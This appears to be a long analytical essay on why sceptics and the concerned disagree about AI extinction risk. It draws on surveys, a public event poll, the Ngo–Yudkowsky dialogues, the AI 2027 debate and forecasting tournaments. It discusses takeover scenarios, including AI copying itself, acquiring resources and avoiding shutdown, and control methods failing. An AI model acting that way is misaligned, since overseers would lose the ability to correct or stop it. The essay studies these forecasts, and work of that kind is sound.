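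One reader who replied to Sempere thought that selection mattered much less than he supposed. The reader argued that people who work on AI risk look for flaws in their own arguments more than apologists do, and that the field is old enough for a tenfold difference in effort to matter little. If the concerned had found 49 of their 50 considerations and the sceptics 45 of theirs, a newcomer would see a nearly even balance. The reader also thought that social pressure worked more against worrying about AI than for it, because a story about machines killing everyone sounds like science fiction and most people never get past that. Time to think and friends to talk to had helped the reader judge the idea on its merits.

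The point about science fiction is good, since a stranger's ridicule is no better as evidence than a friend's approval. The claim to be unusually self-critical is harder to accept, because people are poor judges of their own biases. The argument from the field's age works only if sceptics have searched thoroughly too. The reader thought people had put plenty of effort into finding arguments against the danger, but mostly the shallow effort that goes into a newspaper column or a chat at work. If that is right, the best sceptical arguments may not have been found yet.

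### Familiarity and concern among experts

If studying AI safety reveals the danger, people who know more about it should be more worried. To test this, Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine learning conference. The roughly 10% who replied rated their familiarity with four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety, and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI.

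For each safety term, around 60% of the experts had never heard of it or knew only the name. One term was "instrumental convergence", the idea that machines with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Another was "scalable oversight", meaning ways for people to supervise AI that is more capable than they are.

In Field's survey, experts who were more familiar with AI safety concepts tended to be more worried. Of those who knew at least a fair amount about scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. Experts who were more familiar with instrumental convergence also tended to agree less that people overstate the catastrophic risks (a correlation of −0.23). Field calls the link between unfamiliarity and low concern strong, but a correlation of that size accounts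 for only about 5% of the variation in answers.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. That may be true, but the selection model predicts the same pattern even if the research is mistaken, because people who found the argument unconvincing had little reason to learn its vocabulary. Much of the correlation may also come from the few safety researchers in the sample, who tended to know the terms and were by far the most worried. People already interested in the subject may have been more likely to reply, too.

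In one part of the survey, Field avoided the selection problem by randomly giving each expert one of four short texts: a passage by the computer scientist Stuart Russell on keeping AI under human control, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, an extract from Aschenbrenner's essay, or a magazine article that did not mention extinction. If one group had become more worried than the others, its members' earlier interests could not have explained the difference. Field found no significant effect. But the reading took less than five minutes, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of years of study. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have detected only a very large effect.

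### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports on a longer exposure. Soares, by then MIRI's president, spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI would threaten human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience had another 13. The two men polled the audience before and after the event and could match both sets of answers for 89 people. One had never heard of the subject. The others divided as follows.

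| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The more of the arguments people had heard before, the less the evening changed their views. This is reasonable if they had already weighed the arguments, since nobody should count the same argument twice, but it would also happen if they had stopped listening. The two experts who lowered their estimates may have been taking Kestin's counterarguments seriously, but two people are far too few to establish a pattern.

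Before the talk, familiarity with the arguments had no significant link with people's estimates. If long study showed people the danger, the best-read members of the audience should have arrived more worried than the newcomers. This is only weak evidence against the value of immersion, because newcomers who choose to attend a talk on human extinction are probably more worried than most people. By the end, those who had heard least about the subject beforehand tended to give higher estimates than those who had heard most. Either an hour with Soares taught them something that experts had missed, or it worried them more than a fuller knowledge of the subject would have.

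The study had no comparison group. A talk by a sceptic might have moved the same newcomers just as far in the other direction.

### Philosophers and the runaway boxcar

Research on philosophers offers another test of whether years of argument make a person's judgement more reliable. In one puzzle, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In one version, someone can save them by switching it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In another, someone can save them by pushing a hiker with a heavy backpack into its path. People usually judge the push more harshly. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found that the order in which people read the two versions affected their judgements, although it shouldn't, and that it affected professional philosophers about as much as other people.

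Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, then looked for a kind of experience that would keep the order of the cases from affecting people's judgments. They tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Overall, 24% gave the switch and the push the same moral rating if they read about the switch first, and 45% did so if they read about it second. Philosophers who claimed expertise on this puzzle, or who said they already had a stable opinion about it, were no less affected. Asking people to reflect and making them wait 15 seconds before answering did not reduce the effect.

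Wording mattered even more. The participants chose between two responses to a disaster, such as saving 200 of 800 people for certain or taking a one in four chance of saving all 800. Among the philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the question described the outcomes as deaths, and 32% did when it described the same outcomes as lives saved. Among the other participants, the figures were 83% and 43%.

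Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann got slightly more favorable results for experts in a later study, which they discuss in Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*. They tested five well-known biases, and ethicists still showed some of them but did slightly better than laypeople.

These were quick reactions to short stories. Opinions about AI depend more on facts and form over years, so they may not have the same weakness. But people who have worked through all the replies about the off switch often still disagree because one step seems right to some of them and wrong to others. Philosophers' experience suggests that long acquaintance with an argument may not make such impressions much steadier, and that feeling settled about an impression is no sign that it is stable. An experimenter could give experienced AI researchers a new argument and a new objection in random order and see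 whether those who read the argument first end up more worried.

### Signs of insight

Both insight and entrenchment make people agree with their colleagues and feel confident, so an outsider needs another way to tell them apart. One useful sign is how often people change their minds after joining the field.

Suppose years of study do correct mistakes. If the argument is sound, 20 of the 44 doubters who stayed come to accept it, and 5 of the 96 believers give it up. If it is unsound, 5 of the 45 doubters come to accept it, and 40 of the 80 believers give it up. Believers then make up 79% of the field if the argument is sound and 36% if it is unsound, so their agreement is now evidence of whether it is sound. But people who lose their belief may also leave the field. If 35 of the 40 who gave up an unsound argument left, believers would make up 50% of the field instead of 36%, so an accurate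 count has to include the people who left.

Few organisations seem to keep such records, but there are individual cases. In her talk *Will AI end everything*, Katja Grace, who led the survey of 2,778 researchers, recalls that an acquaintance told her in 2008 to drop what she was doing and work on AI risk. She wasn't convinced, but she said she would think about it, and she kept thinking about it. As with lab employees, people who started out unpersuaded provide better evidence, and Sempere's move away from his earlier views is useful for a similar reason. If both kinds of change are common, people in the field are probably responding to arguments and not just to their friends.

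Someone who puts the risk at 20% and expects further reading to raise her estimate to 40% should already be at 40%. If the members of a group nearly always become more worried as they read more, then either their initial estimates were too low or something besides evidence is moving them. A big surprise can push everyone the same way for a while, as ChatGPT may have done, but it can't explain why each new member goes through the same change.

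The cleanest test would be a much longer version of Field's experiment. Researchers could recruit 200 people with no settled opinion and pay them to study the subject for six months, whatever they concluded. Everyone would read the same texts, but chance would give half of them tutors from the concerned and the other half sceptical tutors. If both groups finished near 10%, the arguments would seem to be doing the persuading. If one group finished at 20% and the other at 1%, the tutors would. (Agreement between the groups would not prove them right, since the texts might share a mistake.)

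Without such an experiment, a researcher can at least compare her present opinion with her first impression. If the argument convinced her in the first week, that may be why she is in the field, and her years there are weaker evidence for the argument than they seem to her.

### Long-standing sceptics

Selection also favours the sceptics. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* mentions that career choices may bias AI researchers towards low estimates of the risk, since people who think a technology could kill everyone may prefer not to build it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 students think this about AI, and 10% of them go into AI research, compared with 30% of the rest. Only 10 of the resulting 280 researchers (fewer than 4%) would share the worry, compared with 10% of the students. This gap would exist before any of them had learned anything about AI. Some of the unworried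 researchers would then spend decades among colleagues who shared their lack of concern and funded their work.

Most sceptics have immersed themselves in other subjects, such as neural networks or forecasting, rather than in the arguments for catastrophe. People worried about catastrophe could reasonably ask them to read more about AI safety before dismissing the case. But sceptics' unfamiliarity with the arguments doesn't show that reading them would change their minds. People who think astrology is nonsense rarely know much of its vocabulary, and few astronomers would think better of it after studying it for a year.

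Bengio's change of mind is also good evidence for the danger, because it meant accepting that his life's work might do harm. If a concerned researcher became a sceptic after years of study, and lost a job or friends over it, that would be similarly good evidence against it.

A sceptic whose opinion has never changed is harder to interpret. LeCun can reasonably say that machines' progress in mathematics is little evidence of whether they will escape human control. But if he would have given the same answer before and after every advance since 2023, his decades in the field are weaker evidence of safety than if some of those advances had worried him and later results had reassured him.

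## Public dialogues between the two camps

Some of the people who have studied the arguments about AI the longest have debated each other in public, and the transcripts are available. An outsider can search them for moments when one person asked for a reason and the other could not give one.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on sudden takeoff

In 2008 Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued on the blog Overcoming Bias about whether powerful AI would arrive suddenly. Yudkowsky worried about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI keeps making itself better at AI research until it is far ahead of everyone. Hanson expected a more gradual rise. By Yudkowsky's account, Hanson thought an AI would need separate training for each kind of work because little would carry over between them. Yudkowsky answered that people design cars even though no part of the human brain evolved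 for it, so one general ability can cover many kinds of work.

They did not reach agreement. Thirteen years later, in the first of several conversations with Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, Yudkowsky said that events had gone further in his direction than he had dared to argue. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had a simpler design than he had thought necessary and could do a wider range of things. Ngo agreed that GPT-3 was evidence for Yudkowsky's view over Hanson's. But AI had also become powerful without any recursive self-improvement, because companies trained it on far more computing power.

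Yudkowsky admitted in a later conversation with Ngo that he had missed this. He said he had concentrated on the most interesting way for AI to advance and on his best argument against Hanson, and had let an audience that took Hanson seriously influence him. He said he should instead have asked how reality might differ from his own view in either direction. He still believed that a sufficiently smart AI would improve itself very fast, and said his old argument had been correct but about a later stage. Ngo replied that the argument became incorrect if it depended on the unstated assumption that nothing else would matter first, and Yudkowsky accepted that.

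This account is mostly Yudkowsky's, and Hanson might judge the debate differently. But it shows how a dialogue can mislead both participants. They argued about the possibilities between their positions, and later events fell largely outside that range.

### Exercises that nobody knows how to set

MIRI hosted the 2021 conversations in a chat forum, and Soares moderated them. Ngo agreed that people would find it very hard to control arbitrarily capable AIs, but he was more hopeful than Yudkowsky because he expected AIs to do much of the safety research before they became dangerous. He thought an AI might become far better than any human at proving theorems without having any goals in the outside world.

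Yudkowsky thought that such abilities could not be separated so easily. A system trained to drive red cars very well can also nearly drive blue ones, whether or not its developers want that. He believed that brilliant science and taking over the world similarly draw on the same patterns of thought. Ngo objected that evolution had shaped human brains to compete for power and hardly at all to do science, so a brilliant scientist should be easier to build than a brilliant conqueror. Yudkowsky replied that Ngo would keep overestimating how separable the two were until he learned what they had in common.

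Ngo suggested discussing what the abilities had in common. Yudkowsky answered that he had not had much luck explaining this to anyone, and that some things "defeat my abilities as an explainer". He proposed that Ngo could instead adjust for his ignorance even if he still could not see the connection, because someone who cannot see how two abilities are connected will predictably treat them as more separate than they are.

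That advice is sound if the connection exists, but the dispute was about whether it does. Ngo needed another reason to trust Yudkowsky's understanding, and Yudkowsky offered his success against Hanson over GPT-3. Christensen's Independence principle requires this sort of outside reason. But it was a single success, judged by Yudkowsky himself, and it concerned how widely abilities spread, not whether they bring dangerous goals. On that second question, Ngo counted GPT-3 as some evidence against Yudkowsky, because it could reason about many subjects while hardly pursuing goals. Yudkowsky thought that GPT-3 relied on many shallow memorised patterns and so was a poor guide to deeper minds.

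In the later conversation, Ngo asked about utility. Expected utility theory holds that a consistent decision-maker acts as if it gave every outcome a number and chose the option with the highest average. Yudkowsky said that Ngo would have to do "homework exercises I don't know how to prescribe" to understand this as he did. One set might involve finding ways to drain money from agents whose choices seem to break the theory. Yudkowsky thought that working through a few dozen such cases might teach Ngo more than a definition could. For example, suppose a man prefers tea to coffee, juice to tea and coffee to juice, and will pay a penny for each swap. Someone can trade him tea for his coffee, then juice for the tea, then coffee for the juice, which leaves him with his original drink and three pence less.

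He believed that few of the people he argued with had ever found a simple pattern and used it to predict cases it did not obviously cover. In an unusually plain claim to tacit knowledge, he said that his own views came from doing this before he tried to argue for them, so "trying to convey the real source of the knowledge feels doomed".

Yudkowsky also said that when he can see where such exercises would lead him, he changes his mind at once without doing them. That is good practice, but Ngo could not see where the exercises led. He had to rely on Yudkowsky's assurance, which a teacher of a false theory could also honestly give.

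Ngo responded by asking what the theory predicts, and wondered whether its successes in economics were important evidence for it. Yudkowsky thought the Apollo space programme was much deeper evidence, since people had evolved for a very different life and reached the Moon anyway. The example may illustrate the idea well, but both men already knew about the Moon landings, and many theories of intelligence are consistent with them. A successful prediction of something neither man yet knew would have given Ngo more reason to do the homework.

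Some of the misunderstanding was only about words. Yudkowsky had written that people should hold their minds open for a miracle. Ngo took a miracle to be an event of negligible probability, so he had not read this as practical advice. Yudkowsky meant a hopeful development his theory did not lead him to expect. He put the chance of being saved by one at less than 10%, largely because humanity seemed unprepared to take advantage of it. Ngo then said he was much less sure how far they disagreed about how AIs would think. At another point they discussed whether "you" could see honour as a means to an end, and found out afterwards that by "you" Ngo had meant the honourable person and Yudkowsky had meant an onlooker.

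Each man also conceded a point. Yudkowsky accepted that an AI might prove a theorem slightly too hard for humans by combining wide memory with deep search, without becoming dangerous. Ngo accepted that people's desire for power does not come only from its resemblance to things they evolved to do.

The mathematics that OpenAI published in October 2026 is therefore only limited evidence for Ngo's view over Yudkowsky's. If Ngo's view gave an 80% chance that AI would make great progress in mathematics without disaster, and Yudkowsky's gave 50%, the result would multiply the odds in Ngo's favour by only 1.6. (The percentages are invented, but Yudkowsky said that his theory ruled out very little.) Today's leading models also carry out long tasks on their own, which fits the story of the red and blue cars. But companies deliberately train them to do this, so it is weak evidence that the ability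 arises without such training.

### Christiano's change of mind

Paul Christiano expected AI to make substantial progress before it could rapidly improve itself. When Ngo asked Yudkowsky how far Christiano's arguments had shifted his views, Yudkowsky could not remember them having any effect. His views had shifted because of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, and the success of neural networks in general. Yudkowsky and Christiano held their own conversations that autumn. By MIRI's description, the last one began with forecasts about AI's near future and went on to how human intelligence evolved and how powerful it is. They had turned to questions that could be checked against events, including when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

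Christiano is now much more alarmed about how fast AI is advancing. He sees a one in three chance of an AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nothing slows development, Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano*. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano puts the chance of disaster at 50% if companies press ahead as fast as they can.

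Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, presents Christiano's new predictions as a reaction to METR's report on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, so they don't show that he has come to share Yudkowsky's insight. Christiano also still hopes that AIs will work out how to control superintelligence while progress is accelerating. Ngo expressed a similar hope in 2021, which Yudkowsky rejected, and the people most worried about AI still disagree about it.

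Mowshowitz complains that people who changed their forecasts after METR's report should have believed the companies months earlier. The complaint is partly fair, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their internal pace. But METR had seen the confidential evidence and had no product to sell, so readers had good reason to trust its conclusions more than the companies' own.

### Two forecasts and a joint statement

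In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI changes the world within a decade by more than the Industrial Revolution did. They drew on trends, war games and experience at OpenAI, among other things. Twelve days later, the Knight First Amendment Institute published a rival view, *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming anything like a separate species.

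Several debates followed, including one between Kokotajlo and Narayanan in Bankless' *LIMITLESS* (2025), and each side came to describe the other as hard to reach. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the team behind *AI 2027*, calls the biggest disagreement "paradigmatic". The team expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement that will make their opponents' estimates of AI's limits irrelevant, and adds that "the strongest response we can offer their claims is our entire corpus". Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, wrote that it is hard to understand one worldview when committed to another. Both may be right, but the difficulty affects both sides equally, so it gives neither an advantage.

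At a workshop in July 2025, Kapoor and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini spent two days with Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, looking for strong disagreements about the near future. They were surprised to find none. That November both teams signed *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a statement in Asterisk listing eleven points of agreement.

Much of the progress came from defining "strong AGI", which the statement uses to mean AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything they do faster and more cheaply. The *AI 2027* camp conceded that AI will be a normal technology until roughly that point. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that if anyone builds and deploys strong AGI within a decade, things will not be normal at all and their view will have failed. Everyone agreed that nobody has solved the problem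 of making AI behave as intended, that AI should not control critical systems, and that a secret burst of self-improvement would be dangerous.

The two sides still disagreed about how strong AGI could come about. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers can't build it in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from the real world, which responds slowly. *AI 2027* predicts that progress will speed up dramatically once AI automates AI research. It also predicts that methods of controlling AI from outside will fail as AI becomes more and more superhuman. Narayanan and Kapoor put more trust in those methods.

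The two sides agree about the near future. If they give the same probability to everything that might happen before 2029, each event has a likelihood ratio of one, and three years of news should leave them as far apart as they started. They could also both be wrong. They expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but less than a year after they made that forecast, OpenAI's model had made progress on hundreds of mathematical problems.

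### The exchange in 2026

The agreement about the near term did not last. In 2025 all the signatories thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. Tadepalli (2026) writes in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that by November 2026 the AI Futures Project gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would match or exceed top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027.

Tadepalli explains why METR's report can rationally change one side's views a lot and a sceptic's hardly at all. The report is evidence that AI is automating AI research. People who expect slow progress mostly doubt the next step, from an AI that excels at AI research to one that excels at everything, because they think other fields lack the necessary data. The report does not cover that step.

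Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, now take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still think that human and organisational change will set the pace. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and are testing whether AI agents can do open-ended research. Expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers in the first tests. They plan to repeat the tests with better models, and both sides can follow the results.

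Kokotajlo also debated Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). The host began by saying that Kokotajlo expected AI to kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo corrected him, saying he expected humans to lose control unless the companies slowed down substantially. The main disagreement was over whether better AI could keep speeding up AI research without more chips or new data. Erdil, who works inside a frontier lab, was less alarmed than Kokotajlo. He put the chance of this leading to extreme superintelligence within about three years at 10% to 20%, while Kokotajlo put it at over 50%. Their odds differ by a factor of at least four to nine, far less than the factor of 208 between the groups in the adversarial collaboration.

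### What podcast guests disagree about

A handful of dialogues may not be typical. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied nearly 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, known for long interviews with scientists and technologists. They used language models to summarise what each guest said about AI's risks and effects, then to break each summary into conclusions and their premises. Two models did each task separately and a third combined their answers. Human reviewers checked 200 of the resulting arguments and had no reservations about 196.

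The models sorted premises into five types and then compared arguments from opposite sides, even when the two guests had never met. On existential risk, this produced 7,526 pairs of arguments with incompatible conclusions. Within each pair, the models looked for root disagreements, those that would remain if the guests resolved the others.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
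| --- | --- | --- |
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present or past facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitions | 5.5% | 4.1% |

LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how quickly AI will advance and whether people could recover from its mistakes. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and good AIs to block harmful ones, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy compares keeping a superintelligence safe for ever to building a perpetual motion machine, and thinks there would be no second chance after a failure.

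The small share for values is not very surprising, since few podcast guests argue for human extinction. People could still disagree about how much risk is worth taking for the benefits of AI. The same method found a larger role for values in arguments about AI companions, so the method can detect values when they matter.

Koçak and colleagues also found that guests left about a third of their causal premises unstated, so some reasons fail to get across simply because nobody says them. The study can't show why people hold their causal beliefs. If a guest had an insight he could not express, the models would at best record its conclusion as another premise.

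### Four explanations of failure

A dialogue might fail because one person has an insight he cannot share, the two have different priors, they use words differently, or the argument is weak. Each cause would leave different signs in a transcript.

| Explanation | What would favour it |
| --- | --- |
| Unshareable insight | The speaker can't state the missing step but keeps getting new cases right |
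| Different priors | Both state each other's case accurately and accept the same evidence, but start from different comparisons |
| Different meanings | The disagreement shrinks when someone defines a term |
| Weak argument | The speaker can't supply a step when asked, and explains results only after they are known |

Some of the failure clearly came from people using the same terms differently. The word "miracle" confused Ngo, and defining strong AGI helped produce eleven points of agreement. Mowshowitz points out that "timelines" can refer to the arrival of a certain kind of AI, the point when humans can no longer change course, or everybody's death. But large disagreements remained after people clarified their terms, and definitions account for only about 4% of the root disagreements in the podcast study.

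Different priors best explain the disagreement in the *AI 2027* exchange. The two teams understood each other well enough to write a joint statement, and they agreed about the next few years, but one team starts from the history of electricity and the internet and the other from recent trends in AI. People also differ in how far they trust an abstract argument when there is little direct evidence, which may be why Ngo kept asking for predictions and Yudkowsky kept returning to the theory. But as Cowen and Hanson argued, calling such differences priors doesn't justify them.

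Telling an unshareable insight from a weak argument is much harder, because either would explain why Yudkowsky could not give an explanation when Ngo asked for one in 2021. If, say, half of the people with a real insight would get stuck at such a point, and 80% of people with a faulty argument would, then someone who had thought the two equally likely should lower the chance of a real insight from 50% to 38%. So the failure counts against Yudkowsky, but not heavily, and his argument could be weak even if its conclusion is true.

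Collins's laser builders could not write down everything they knew either, but scientists who visited them went home and built working lasers. If Yudkowsky's understanding is of the same kind, people who acquire it should become better than equally clever people without it at predicting which AI abilities will appear together. A sceptic could check their predictions without doing the exercises, though somebody would first have to work out which exercises to set.

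## Structured collaborations between sceptics and the concerned

In a public debate people can dodge awkward questions, and conceding a point in front of an audience is embarrassing. The Forecasting Research Institute removed some of these obstacles by paying sceptics and concerned people to work through their differences in private. It also recorded how far their probabilities moved. If the two camps disagreed mainly because they had never explained their views properly, their estimates should have converged.

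### Paying people to persuade

The Forecasting Research Institute began with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 forecasters took part between June and October 2022. Some were superforecasters and the rest were experts, mostly on dangers such as AI, nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. They went through four stages of forecasting and discussion.

Forecasting tournaments normally reward accuracy, but no one could be rewarded for correctly predicting human extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that slow feedback makes ordinary tournaments a poor fit for existential risk. The institute therefore also paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts.

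The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be proved embarrassingly wrong. They point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. Real insight into the distant future could also produce that pattern, but it would not explain why the same people overestimated how worried the other participants were. Those forecasters may have spent too much time with people who agreed with them.

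Participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for nuclear weapons and diseases. A feel for neural networks is no reason to fear nuclear war, so part of the disagreement about AI probably comes from a more general outlook. (Part of the correlation could be legitimate, since AI might make the other dangers worse.)

Some participants blamed the format for the lack of movement. In comments on the institute's announcement, one recalled waiting more than a week for replies from about a dozen mostly anonymous teammates, whose notes often seemed hastily written. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. So the tournament did not show whether people who had absorbed each other's arguments would still disagree.

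### Eight weeks of argument

The institute's next project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what would settle their dispute. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe bringing together 11 sceptics and 11 concerned people in April and May 2023. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the field well.

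The work lasted eight weeks, and the institute paid people by the hour. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The institute asked the sceptics to read a series of essays on why AI might be dangerous, and most of them also attended question sessions with outside experts. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which each had to summarise the other's view.

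The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse in which the population stayed below one million, or annual world economic output stayed below $1 trillion, for at least a million years.

| | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
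| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |

The gap between the medians shrank from a factor of about 333 in odds to the factor of 208 used earlier, but the discussions seem to have caused little of this. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously. (GPT-4 had come out in March.) Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error, and the sceptics' mean fell slightly. As the Harvard event also suggested, arguments seem to move newcomers much more than people who already hold a considered opinion.

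Misunderstanding does not explain the result very well. At the end, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the best three arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists largely matched. For low risk, both groups said that many things would have to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard and that the arguments for danger are mostly theoretical. For high risk, both said that progress is fast, that nobody knows how to make AI share human aims and that companies have reasons to be careless. When arguing the concerned side, one sceptic complained of the sceptics' "smug dismissiveness".

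Someone can summarise an argument without feeling its force, and Rosenberg and colleagues accept that a deeper understanding might take longer to develop. Some participants also thought the other side had misunderstood them. But if the summaries are a fair guide, the two groups ended up roughly where van Inwagen and Lewis did, knowing each other's arguments but still unconvinced.

### The search for cruxes

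The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change someone's opinion on the main dispute. They and the organisers came up with about 250 candidates, nearly all of which would be settled by 2030. For the most promising ones, each person estimated how likely the event in question was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened.

Imagine a concerned participant who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and finds a crux with a 20% chance of happening. If it happens she will drop to 6.2%, and if it doesn't she will rise to 29.7%. These figures fit together because the average of her possible future opinions, weighted by their probabilities, has to equal her present one:

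0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

The large drop from 25% to 6.2% would happen only one time in five. Otherwise, her estimate would move by less than five points. By the usual mathematical measure, the crux would on average resolve only about 5% of her uncertainty, where 100% would mean learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. That was typical of the best crux that each concerned participant found for themselves. The sceptics' own best cruxes typically resolved just under 10%, although they had much less uncertainty to resolve.

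A crux that informs one person may not reduce the disagreement between two people. The best shared crux was whether METR, or a similar group, would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a typical pair, under the aliases Blake and Yael.

| | Chance of the finding | Risk now | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't |
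| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blake (sceptic) | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (concerned) | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

They now differ by 22.7 percentage points. A finding that AI had these abilities would widen the gap to about 30 points, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. Without such a finding, the gap would narrow to about 19 points. When the two outcomes are weighted by how likely the pair think they are, the gap should shrink by only about 5%. The sceptics would therefore barely move towards the concerned, and most of the expected narrowing would come from years passing without such a finding.

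Many events that people commonly argue about were not cruxes. The median person on each side said that faster American economic growth, or a law requiring tests before companies release AI models, would not change their estimate. Success in mathematics would have made little difference. The median concerned participant gave AI a 10% chance of solving novel mathematical problems by 2030, and the median sceptic gave it 20%. If that happened, the concerned expected to put the risk at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%. The manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 look like an example of what both groups thought unlikely, and the participants were probably right that it would not settle their argument.

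Other fields also have trouble finding good shared tests. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* reports on part of an adversarial collaboration between rival theories of consciousness. It explains that when every theory must make a prediction about the same experiment, researchers may settle on an experiment that is peripheral to the theories' main claims. The AI participants had a similar problem, since the events they could check by 2030 provided little evidence about 2100.

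### Whose change of mind would count

For each group, the most informative question that events would settle by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics' question was whether the median superforecaster from the tournament would put extinction from AI at 5% or more. If so, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%. The concerned group's question was whether at least three of five named safety researchers, including Christiano, Soares and Ngo, would say they had halved their estimates of catastrophe. If so, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 6%.

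The groups gave much less weight to each other's experts. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about safety researchers said that it would not affect their view at all. One explained that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me". The concerned would give some weight to alarm among superforecasters, but less than to their own side.

If a peer whose judgement you trust changes her mind, she has probably seen something that would change yours, so it makes sense to learn from her. But this works only if some peers respond to evidence directly, rather than all waiting for one another to change their minds.

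Ignoring the other group is harder to defend. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants who find the other side's reasoning flawed today expect that side to change its mind for equally bad reasons. If a sceptic distrusts safety researchers only because he thinks they are wrong about AI, he is relying on the reasoning under dispute, which Christensen's principle of Independence forbids. He could point to the superforecasters' record on short-term questions, which is a proper reason to trust superforecasters more but doesn't justify giving safety researchers no weight.

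### Long chains of reasoning

The two groups also disagreed about how far to trust an argument with many steps. Sceptics tended to say that many things must go wrong before humanity dies out, while the concerned tended to say that many things must go right for it to survive. One participant called these ways of thinking "default-success" and "default-failure".

The way people break the question into steps can greatly change their estimates. Someone who thinks a catastrophe requires six things to go wrong, each with a one in three chance once the earlier ones have happened, will put the risk at 0.14%. Someone who thinks survival requires three things to go right, each with a 93% chance, will put it at about 20%. Each step sounds reasonable, and the results are close to the two groups' medians. A person who finds both lists plausible has made a mistake, perhaps by forgetting that one failure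 can make the next much more likely.

Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that AI would wipe out a species that had lasted for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned thought it was the claim that humans would survive alongside something much cleverer, given that many large mammals died out when humans arrived.

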